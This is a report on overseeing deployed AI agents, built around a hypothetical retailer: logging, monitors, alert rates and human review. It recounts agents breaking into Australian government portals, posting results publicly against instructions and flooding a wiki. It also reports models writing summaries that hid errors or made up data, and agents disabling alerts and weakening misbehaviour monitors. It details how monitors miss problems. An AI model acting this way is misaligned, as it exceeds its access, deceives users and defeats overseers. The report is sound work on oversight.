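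The next check is shadow running, in which the agent forecasts in real time while the existing method still decides the orders. The agent can't have seen the sales it is forecasting, because they haven't happened yet, and its mistakes don't affect the orders. But shadow running is slow: the retailer has to wait seven weeks to score the first six-week forecast, and a three-month trial in spring gives little evidence of how well the agent would forecast at Christmas. It also can't show what would have happened if the retailer had ordered what the agent suggested.

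To learn that, the retailer has to let the agent's forecasts drive some real orders, a form of gradual release. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a similar trial at the fashion retailer Zalando, which tested prices instead of demand forecasts. Zalando compared algorithmic with manual pricing in 23 tests that lasted a week on average and covered 6.2 million articles. Profit was 6% higher with the algorithm, and Zalando then put the algorithm into production. A week can be long enough to compare prices, which take effect at once, but not orders that arrive six weeks later.

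Stock left over from one week can also distort a trial of forecasts. Suppose the retailer uses the agent one week and its old method the next. If the old method leaves more unsold kettles, the agent starts its weeks with stock bought under the old method, and its results look better than they should. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) shows this bias in theory and in simulations. If the old method tended to forecast too low and the agent corrects this, the agent leaves more stock behind and the bias favors the old method instead. Testing the two methods on separate products would avoid this particular problem.

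Once the agent's forecasts routinely drive orders, limits can send unusual estimates to a person before noon on Thursday. The retailer might hold any order over $5,000 that differs by more than half from the simple rival's. If that catches 1% of 30,000 estimates a week, checking them at five minutes each would take 25 hours. The threshold should be lower for orders that are expensive to cancel. Limits on individual products miss an error that affects them all. If the agent raised every estimate by 20%, no product would exceed its limit, but a retailer that normally spends $2 million a week would spend $400,000 too much. A second limit on total spending would catch that.

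### What people add when they change a forecast

Companies have long employed people to adjust computer forecasts, so there is better evidence about this kind of review than about most others. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four supply-chain companies. At three of them, people's adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

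An earlier account of the research, Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), identifies the companies as a food company, a pharmaceutical company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. At the first three, adjustments reduced MAPE by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when someone raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and only 580 sell. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points with only downward adjustments.

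They think that people make large adjustments only when they have good information, because a large mistake attracts a manager's attention. People often make small changes to show that they have done some work. If so, asking reviewers to make bigger changes wouldn't help, and it would be better to discourage changes that nobody can give a reason for. The reviews also took time. The pharmaceutical company held 17 meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of staff time.

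The retailer's staff adjusted about 8% of more than 26,000 forecasts a week, and upward adjustments raised MAPE from 32% to 65%. These results are less bad than they look, because the staff were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the busiest weeks, rather than likely sales. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then adjusting for the costs of ordering too much or too little.

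Language models seem to need the same separation. Baek and colleagues varied the cost of holding unsold stock relative to the cost of losing a sale. When holding stock became much cheaper, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the formula, but only from 74% to 76% when Gemini 3 Flash placed the orders alone. With fixed delivery times, the best results came from having the model estimate demand and the formula calculate the order.

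Accuracy is only a means to profit, which Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*. In the experiment, merchants at a car-parts retailer could override a data-driven tool's decisions about which products to stock, which depend on expected demand. The overrides reduced the profitability of the tool's decisions by 5.77%.

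Within that average, the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones, according to Kesavan and Kushwaha's working paper. A new product has a short sales history, so a merchant who has talked to suppliers and mechanics may know more than the data shows. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that merchants might choose the products and let an algorithm distribute them among the stores.

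Reviewers with too many recommendations to check can also override them too often, although deferring to machines is the better-known danger. IESE Business School describes research at the fashion retailer Zara, where most managers were more likely to depart from a pricing tool's suggestions when they had too many to check. Clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions led the managers who overrode the tool most to follow it more often.

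Baek and colleagues ran the closest test of people working with an AI agent that places orders, a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed stock in a simulation based on real sales data. In one arrangement, participants saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning and decided each order themselves. In another, the agent placed the orders and participants could give it guidance every four periods.

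| Who decided the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Formula alone** | 0.376 |
| **Person advised by the formula** | 0.466 |
| **Agent alone** | 0.482 |
| **Agent with a person's guidance every four periods** | 0.464 |
| **Person advised by the agent** | 0.534 |

People who decided each order improved on the agent, most clearly when it had missed a lost delivery. Occasional guidance did no better than leaving the agent alone. People were most useful before the commitment point, which is evidence against letting an agent act first, at least when its actions are orders. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the difference.

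The experiment doesn't show that the retailer should have someone decide all 30,000 orders, since each participant managed only one product at a time. The retailer's staff would do better to spend their time on new products, expensive orders and missing deliveries.

### Sales that nobody records

Recorded outcomes may be misleading, even though comparing forecasts with them seems the most reliable check. If customers want 100 kettles and the retailer has 60, the database records 60 sales. A forecast of 60 looks perfect because the database doesn't record the unmet demand for the other 40.

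An agent that learns from these records can make the shortage worse. Suppose weekly demand for kettles alternates between 80 and 120. The retailer restocks to the forecast at the start of each week, and every two weeks the agent resets the forecast to the average recorded sales for those two weeks. The forecast starts at 100, the correct average. Sales are then 80 and 100, so the next forecast is 90. Sales are then 80 and 90, so the forecast falls to 85. It keeps falling towards 80, where the recorded error is zero but the retailer loses 40 sales every second week.

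Baek and colleagues assumed that the retailer sees all demand even when stock runs out. This makes it easier for both people and models to learn from past orders than it is in most shops. An online retailer can recover some of the missing information about unmet demand by recording when each product sold out and how many people looked at its page afterwards. It could also keep extra stock of a few randomly chosen products to see how many sell when they don't run out.

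Missing sales can also make a reviewer's decision look better than it was. If a merchant cuts an order from 100 kettles to 60 and all 60 sell, the lower figure looks right even if customers wanted more. If the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied recorded sales instead of demand, this could explain part of the apparent advantage of downward adjustments. Their own explanation, optimism, may still account for most of it.

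A forecast can also bring about what it predicts. Suppose the agent overestimates demand for a deckchair and the retailer buys 3,000. To clear them, the marketing team puts the deckchair on the home page and cuts its price, and all 3,000 sell. A reviewer who later compares the forecast with sales finds no error, although the retailer made less money than it would have from 2,000 sales at full price. Reviewers should therefore look at profit and discounts as well as the number sold.

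### Guidance for American banks

Banks have a similar problem with their lending models. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. American regulators were publishing guidance on such models before AI agents arrived. The version in force in 2026 is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with two other regulators in April to replace guidance from 2011.

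The guidance states that it is not enforceable and that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance describes most of the checks the retailer would use. Developers may test a model on data from a different period and compare it with other models. Validation, which assesses the model's reliability and limits, generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model before then, it can restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its outputs with real outcomes and considers changing the model if errors persist. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get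 the model changed.

The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank could apply it to a conventional statistical forecast, but would rely on its own risk management for an agent that makes the same forecast. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In the meantime, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, examiners had begun asking banks about human oversight and "kill switches".

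The OCC filled part of the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence". The OCC's framework (2026) suggests stronger controls where failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents.

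Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the reversibility of a decision among the factors examiners may consider. The framework adds no new requirements and assigns no fixed controls to its four levels of risk, but it warns that monitoring may be ineffective if people have too little time to intervene. A bank whose agent approves loans within seconds would have to review the forecasts behind them before the agent commits the money, or limit how much the agent can lend before that review.

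## Logging and monitoring: what is recorded and how soon errors are noticed

Some errors will get past staging, gradual release and the checks on forecasts. The retailer can reverse them only if a log records what the agent did and somebody notices the error in time. A log doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and OpenAI discovered this only in August, when it reviewed its records.

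### What a log needs to contain

Suppose a customer complains on Wednesday that a $40 kettle is listed at $400. The database engineer has to find the action that set the price, work out which other prices the same mistake affected, and restore them. The log entry for the kettle would need to contain roughly the following.

| Content | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | "Update this brand's prices from the supplier's new list" | Shows whether the request or the agent was at fault |
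| **Model version** | The exact version, with its settings | Helps find other work by the same version |
| **Tool call and arguments** | Set price, product 4417, $400 | Identifies the faulty action |
| **Identity and authority** | The agent's own account, acting for the pricing manager, limited to one brand | Shows who let the agent act and which permission to withdraw |
| **State before** | $40 | Gives the value to restore |
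| **State after** | $400 | Shows whether anyone has changed the price since |
| **Result** | Accepted at 14:05 on Tuesday | Shows whether the action took effect |

The agent can set a new price without reading the old one, so a log of tool calls alone may not contain the old price. The engineer would then know which prices were wrong but not what they should be. Each log entry also needs its job number. Otherwise the engineer may correct the kettle's price and miss the other 1,999 products in the same job.

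If the agent runs under an employee's login, the log records its actions under that employee's name. The engineer then can't tell whether the agent or the employee changed the price, and can't withdraw the agent's access without locking out the employee too.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many monitoring products support, gives developers a common format for such records. It represents each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time and named fields, and links the spans of one job into a trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* set out how to describe an agent's operations, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* do the same for calls to a model. The retailer's trace might contain one span for the whole price update, one for each model call and one for each tool the agent used. OpenTelemetry also defines fields for the messages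 a model receives, including earlier tool calls with their arguments and results.

The conventions are still changing. In spring 2026, OpenTelemetry marked those for model calls as in development. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Before version 1.37, each message in a conversation could produce its own event, which made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.37 also renamed the field that identifies the model's provider. If one of the retailer's alerts searches for the old name, an upgrade could stop that alert from working without producing an error.

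The standard fields also leave out some of what the engineer needs. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that these fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it, under what limits, or whether those limits held. An auditor will care about these details, even if a developer looking for a bug may not. The retailer would have to add its own fields for them, and should make sure the old price is logged too.

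A log this complete may contain customers' addresses and complaints, so the retailer has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

### Why the agent can't keep its own log

An agent usually ends a job with a summary, but the summary is an unreliable record because a mistake in the work often carries over into it. An agent that misplaces a decimal point while converting 2,000 prices will report that it converted them correctly. Similarly, the agents in Li's tests usually reported success after duplicating an action.

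Summaries can also mislead in worse ways. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, several copies of a model inserted instructions into their summaries that served to hide mistakes or misbehaviour from the user. In another, a model failed to find some earnings figures, made them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. The incidents show that a reviewer can't rely on a model's summaries, but not how common misleading summaries are, because OpenAI selected cases that were unexpected or concerning.

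The software that carries out the agent's tool calls should therefore write the log, making one entry before each call and another afterwards. If the connection fails in between, the log will show an attempted order with no result.

The agent must not be able to alter the log either. Even without any bad purpose, an agent told to free up disk space might delete old log files. The usual protection is to send entries to a separate system where the agent's software can add entries but not change or delete them. The log can also store with each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an entry, the code stored with the next one no longer matches. This reveals tampering but doesn't recover the original, so the retailer still needs a second copy.

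Alert thresholds and monitoring software need the same protection. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the internal monitoring of their behavior (Ghaffary, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, 2026).

Even a protected log can be incomplete. The retailer can check for gaps by comparing the log with a record that the agent's software doesn't produce, such as the database's change history. If the database shows 2,014 price changes and the agent's log shows 2,000, either a person made the other 14 or the agent made them through a route that bypasses the log.

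### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts. Annex III doesn't list kettle pricing, so the retailer's log would probably be voluntary. A European bank whose agent assesses loan applicants would be legally required to keep a log.

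Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the records need only make events traceable to a degree appropriate to the system's purpose. A provider could plausibly meet that standard with a log that explains an error but doesn't contain the earlier state needed to reverse it.

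The duties don't apply yet. Article 12 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed both dates. The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the Annex I date was originally in August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Orrick adds that an Annex III system on the European market before December 2027 generally has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

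Article 19 of the AI Act requires providers to keep the logs, and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* gives 2 December 2027 as its starting date for Annex III systems. Article 26 applies to those systems from the same date. It requires deployers to monitor a system in use and, according to the compliance site agentliability-eu, to keep its logs for at least six months. That is long enough in the example of the retailer's kettle, but some errors take longer to find.

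### Monitors that alert, block or reverse

A monitor can check both an agent's individual actions and measurements of the live system. If it detects a problem, for example after the agent has set 500 wrong prices out of an intended 2,000, the result depends on what the monitor can do next.

| Response | What happens to the prices | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | The 500 stay wrong and the agent continues with the rest | An engineer spends a few minutes checking |
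| **Block** | The 500 stay wrong but the agent stops | Sound work waits until a person restarts it |
| **Automatic reversal** | Software restores the old 500 prices | The shop loses correct prices and someone repeats the work |

An alert alone does not reverse any price changes. Blocking the job limits the damage but may leave some products at the new prices and the rest at the old ones, so the retailer needs to decide in advance whether an engineer should finish a blocked job or undo it.

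Blocking also has to happen before the action is complete. A monitor that checks each action before it runs can prevent a harmful one, but it slows the agent down. At two seconds a check, a job of 300 commands takes ten minutes longer. A monitor that runs alongside the agent avoids this delay, but the action may be complete before the monitor checks it. If a single command changes all 2,000 prices, blocking the next command will not prevent those changes.

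OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor for AI agents. In consequential situations, such as deleting things or transferring sensitive data, it reviews the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misinterpreted its instructions. The monitor can stop the conversation in some set-ups but can only send an alert in others, and it doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. Signing up for alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping.

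OpenAI says that an action may already be complete when the monitor flags it, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo it. An alert that confirms a block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped, so the customer has to check. The alert may give no reason, or only a general category. The customer needs its own log to find and repair the damage, because OpenAI's alerts aren't a complete history.

A false alarm can also be disruptive, because OpenAI offers no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped. The retailer might have to restart a price update partway through. OpenAI also warns that the monitor can miss problems, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the speed that attracts people to such monitors.

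Even a quick response may come too late if outsiders have already seen the result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the company told a model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model also posted them publicly, in a competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but competitors had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. The disclosure did little harm in this case.

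### Nine true alerts and two hundred false ones

Most of an agent's actions are correct, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are wrong, and the monitor flags 90% of the wrong actions and 2% of the correct ones.

True alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alerts: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only 9 of the 209 alerts are true, or about 4%. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

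bd / (bd + (1 − b)f),

where b is the share of actions that are wrong (the base rate), d is the share of wrong actions that the monitor catches, and f is the share of correct actions that it flags. A monitor that caught every error would barely improve the result, to 10 true alerts out of 210. For half of the alerts to be true, the retailer would have to cut false alarms from 2% of correct actions to about 0.09%.

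The monitor is still useful, because its 209 alerts include 9 errors, while 209 actions chosen at random would include 0.2 on average. But checking all 209 alerts at five minutes each takes more than 17 hours. One person on an eight-hour shift can check 96, which would include about four of the nine errors if the order is random. If the rest wait until reversal no longer helps, the chance that someone notices an error in time is about 41%, although the monitor flags 90% of errors.

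Reversing all 209 actions automatically would remove the wait, but the 200 needless reversals would cost $80,000 a day at the cost model's $400 each. Having a person check first leaves the nine errors in place for an extra hour, which costs $1,800 at $200 per error per hour. With a monitor this imprecise, the retailer should have a person decide which actions to reverse, provided that person can get to the alert within hours.

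A second, more careful check could make the queue manageable. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alerts reach a person, who can check them in an hour and a half. The retailer would miss roughly one more error a day. This assumes that the two checks don't miss the same errors. The retailer could also rank alerts by the harm an error would do, so that the reviewer checks an alert about a $4,000 television before one about a $4 spatula.

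### What each hour of delay costs

Delay matters most when an agent repeats an error, as it did with the faulty pricing rule. In general, if an agent makes λ errors an hour for t hours, each error does harm of h an hour and each reversal costs r, the total is

λt(r + ht/2).

The table uses 300 wrong prices an hour, with the cost model's $200 an hour for harm and $400 for each reversal.

| Delay until someone stops and reverses it | Wrong prices | Total cost |
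|---|---|---|
| **5 minutes** | 25 | About $10,000 |
| **30 minutes** | 150 | About $68,000 |
| **3 hours 20 minutes** | 1,000 | About $733,000 |
| **12 hours** | 3,600 | About $5.8 million |

For delays of less than four hours, most of the cost comes from the reversals, so restoring all the prices with one command would help a great deal. For longer delays, most of the cost comes from prices that are still wrong.

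Monitoring can account for a large part of the delay in noticing an error, even if it works perfectly. A measurement that updates once an hour adds half an hour on average. A monitor that reads an agent's session only after the session ends can take much longer. If the agent makes a mistake ten minutes into a three-hour session and the monitor flags it half an hour after the session ends, the delay is 3 hours and 20 minutes. European rules for algorithmic trading require alerts within five seconds, but someone with the authority to act still has to read and understand the alert.

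When errors repeat, the monitor's 90% detection rate may also not apply to each one separately. If 300 wrong prices an hour come from the same misunderstanding, a monitor that misses the first will probably miss the rest. If it does catch them, it may send 300 nearly identical alerts that make other alerts hard to find, so it should group similar alerts.

Counting actions can be an effective check. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts from OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A limit on posts to any one outside site would have caught this without judging their content. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the episode publicly. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, a record that OpenAI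 didn't keep.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it monitors the agents its staff use, and its system has come to intervene more over time. The version described in March 2026 read each session after the session ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A language model examined the agent's tool calls and its reasoning, the text in which the agent works through a problem, and sent suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that flags came within 30 minutes, that the system had examined tens of millions of interactions, and that it left less than 0.1% uncovered. That coverage is impressive, though 0.1% of ten million interactions is still 10,000. At that stage, OpenAI was only planning to block actions before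 they happened.

In July, OpenAI explained why it had gone further. Staff had limited access to a new model that could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI withdrew that access after the model did things that none of the company's tests before deployment had revealed. One problem was that existing controls judged each action separately. Suppose the retailer's agent reads the customer list, saves part of it to a spreadsheet and uploads the spreadsheet to a supplier's website. Each action could be legitimate on its own, but together they give customers' details to a supplier.

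The new monitor examines the whole sequence of actions so far. It can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This makes a false alarm less disruptive than in the version for developers, where a stopped conversation generally can't resume. OpenAI also retrained the model to retain instructions better over long sessions and turned the failures it had seen into new tests.

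OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The evidence is encouraging but weak, because OpenAI gives no numbers, the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, and the test covered only situations that OpenAI already knew about.

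The severity ratings are also debatable. One command that the monitor missed would have tried to end every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it could run, but an organisation assessing its monitor shouldn't count the timeout in the monitor's favour.

OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored access, but it would learn of a circumvention largely through those same safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomes the decision to withdraw the model but argues that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI answers that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some problems will appear only in use. Both can be right, because limited release with monitoring works well only for finding problems that people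 can notice and recover from.

OpenAI has also kept adjusting the first version, which was deliberately cautious, so that it interrupts people less often. OpenAI says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but outsiders can't check that claim without figures for missed problems and false alarms.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may become less informative as models change. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) cites safety researchers who say OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A log of tool calls would still show what such a model did, but a monitor would be less likely to recognise a bad plan before the agent carried it out.

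### Twelve weeks to report a breach

On 18 June 2026, American time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. During internal training and evaluation, the agent was answering a research question about spending on medicines and was supposed to use published figures. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

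Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and messages that the government released and reconstructs what happened after the breach. It dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
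| **11 September** | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI's monitoring failed much more than its logging did. It had the records from the start, but it didn't find the breach until the attack on Hugging Face in July led it to review earlier activity, which meant searching billions of runs.

But even instant detection at OpenAI would not have been enough, because only Services Australia could repair the portal. OpenAI spent four weeks of the delay deciding what to report and how. It then wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day, and the email waited almost 36 hours. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

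The first report was also incomplete. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This matters because an agency can replace exposed credentials only if it knows they were exposed.

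Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". That seems right, provided the disclosure makes clear what is still unknown. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI was reviewing about eleven months of its agents' testing, back to November 2025. A company that deleted its logs after six months, the minimum retention period for deployers under the AI Act, could have examined only about half of those months.

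OpenAI also added real-time monitoring for unauthorised internet activity during training and tests. The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that this allowed the company to alert the government of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, though it is only one case. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says that the Australian government plans a dedicated regulator, so it isn't relying on voluntary reports.

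### Errors that no metric covers

OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian health and crime statistics sites, some of which was hard to classify. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the site's policies. The log shows what the agent requested and received, but not whether it was allowed to make the request.

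Other errors go unnoticed because every measurement looks normal. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a panel discussion, calls these silent failures. One example it gives is semantic drift, where the meaning of data changes but its form stays the same. Suppose a supplier's price list has always included 20% sales tax, and then the supplier starts leaving it out. The agent copies the new figures correctly, so a $40 kettle is now listed at $33.33. Every tool call succeeds, product pages load and payments go through. Sales may even rise, which looks like an improvement on the monitoring screen.

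The retailer could add an alert for falling prices, but it would also go off during every sale. Comparing each week's prices with the previous week's would miss a slow error. A 1% drop each week never looks unusual, but after six months prices are 23% too low. Profit per product is a better measure, as long as the retailer calculates it from its bank records and suppliers' invoices. If the calculation uses the same faulty price list as the agent, it will contain the same mistake.

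Customers report some of the errors that software misses, but they have no reason to report a price that is too low, such as $33.33 for a kettle. If the kettle is listed at $400, they complain or buy one elsewhere. If the retailer's accountants find the missing tax at the end of the quarter, the log will show every affected price and order, but few customers will agree to pay the difference.

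## Human review at checkpoints and after the fact

A person who compares the agent's new prices with a supplier's invoice can see that the sales tax is missing, even if every measurement of the live shop looks normal. Organisations rely on people to find errors like this one. How well that works depends mostly on how much of the agent's output those people check and how carefully.

### A whole batch, every action or a sample

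Suppose the agent has prepared 2,000 price changes. The retailer could have someone review the whole batch in staging, every change soon after it goes live, or only a sample of the live changes.

If someone reviews the batch before promotion, the errors they find never reach a customer. The reviewer also sees all the changes together, so they can sort the products by the ratio of the new price to the old one. Prices with a misplaced decimal point then move to the ends of the list, where the reviewer can find them without reading all 2,000 rows. A price that is 3% too low would stay in the middle, where it is easy to miss. Review also delays the whole batch, and it won't reveal faults that appear only under live traffic.

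Reviewers who check every change after it goes live can use evidence that staging doesn't provide, such as complaints and unusual orders. They can't prevent the first sales at a wrong price, but they can limit how long the price stands. At two minutes a change, reviewing 2,000 changes takes 67 hours, or more than eight working days for one reviewer. To finish within three hours, the retailer would need 23 reviewers.

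A sample is much cheaper but finds few individual errors. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 changes are wrong, the retailer samples 5% of them at random, and reviewers notice 60% of the errors they see. Each error then has a 5% × 60% = 3% chance of discovery. If s is the share sampled, d the share of errors that reviewers notice and k the number of errors, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ = 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%.

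So more often than not, the reviewer finds nothing wrong with a batch that contains 20 errors.

| Changes reviewed | Time needed | Chance of finding any error | Errors still there, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 3 hours 20 minutes | 46% | 19.4 |
| **500** | 16 hours 40 minutes | 96% | 17 |
| **1,000** | 33 hours 20 minutes | Over 99% | 14 |
| **2,000** | 67 hours | Almost certain | 8 |

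Even reviewing everything leaves eight errors, because people miss some of what they look at.

A sample is more useful for measuring quality, though 100 changes measure it only roughly. If a batch had 98 errors, the reviewer would find none in the sample about one time in twenty. After twenty batches like the one in the example, the retailer could expect to have found 12 errors, which is enough to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. Sampling is also a good way to find a mistake that the agent repeats. If one faulty rule had made 200 prices wrong, about ten of them would be in the sample, and the reviewer would almost certainly notice at least one. But a reviewer who doesn't recognise that kind of error would miss all ten.

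The retailer can find more errors by choosing which changes to sample. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are among the 200 most expensive products. If the reviewer takes all 100 changes from that group, the chance of finding at least one error rises to over 99%, and the reviewer finds seven or eight on average. But this sample provides no information about the other 1,800 products, so the retailer should still choose some of its sample at random.

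### When output doubles and the reviewers don't

The best evidence on whether reviewers can keep up with AI comes from software companies, where developers propose changes to shared code in pull requests. Pull request review is a form of checkpoint review because colleagues can comment on a change before someone merges it into the main version.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the 564 developers with at least three active months were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025 (44.3 against 21.2 per active developer). The company labelled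 about 90% of pull requests as written by AI by then.

Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, a larger increase than in output per developer, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **Human review with a written comment** | About 39% | About 21% |
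| **Human approval without comment** | About 50% | About 50% |
| **AI review** | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes that went without human review grew more than the first row suggests. Their share roughly tripled, from 11% to 32%, and the total number of changes also tripled, so about nine times as many went without human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. The records can't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong or no reading at all.

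People reviewed a smaller share of all changes, but they seem to have given the AI-written changes they did review at least normal attention. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

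The company's quality measures barely changed. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if many changes had obviously broken the product, engineers would have had to undo them.

Neither rate shows that review still works. The merge rate stays high if reviewers start to approve changes without reading them, and the revert rate counts only errors that somebody noticed and fixed by undoing the whole change. The retailer's missing sales tax would leave both rates unchanged for months. Even if the revert rate stays flat, the number of reverts grows with the number of changes. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had risen by a factor of 1.4. He and colleagues also checked whether authors were more likely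 to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change. They found no difference, but they couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same file. They accept that these measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

The study covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and a public target. The study did not randomly assign developers to use AI. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, so the study's figures are more independent than most on this subject.

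### Vendor figures, surveys and public code

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is more alarming. Faros, which sells software that measures engineering teams, used records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged without any review, by a human or an AI, rose by 31.3%, and production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%.

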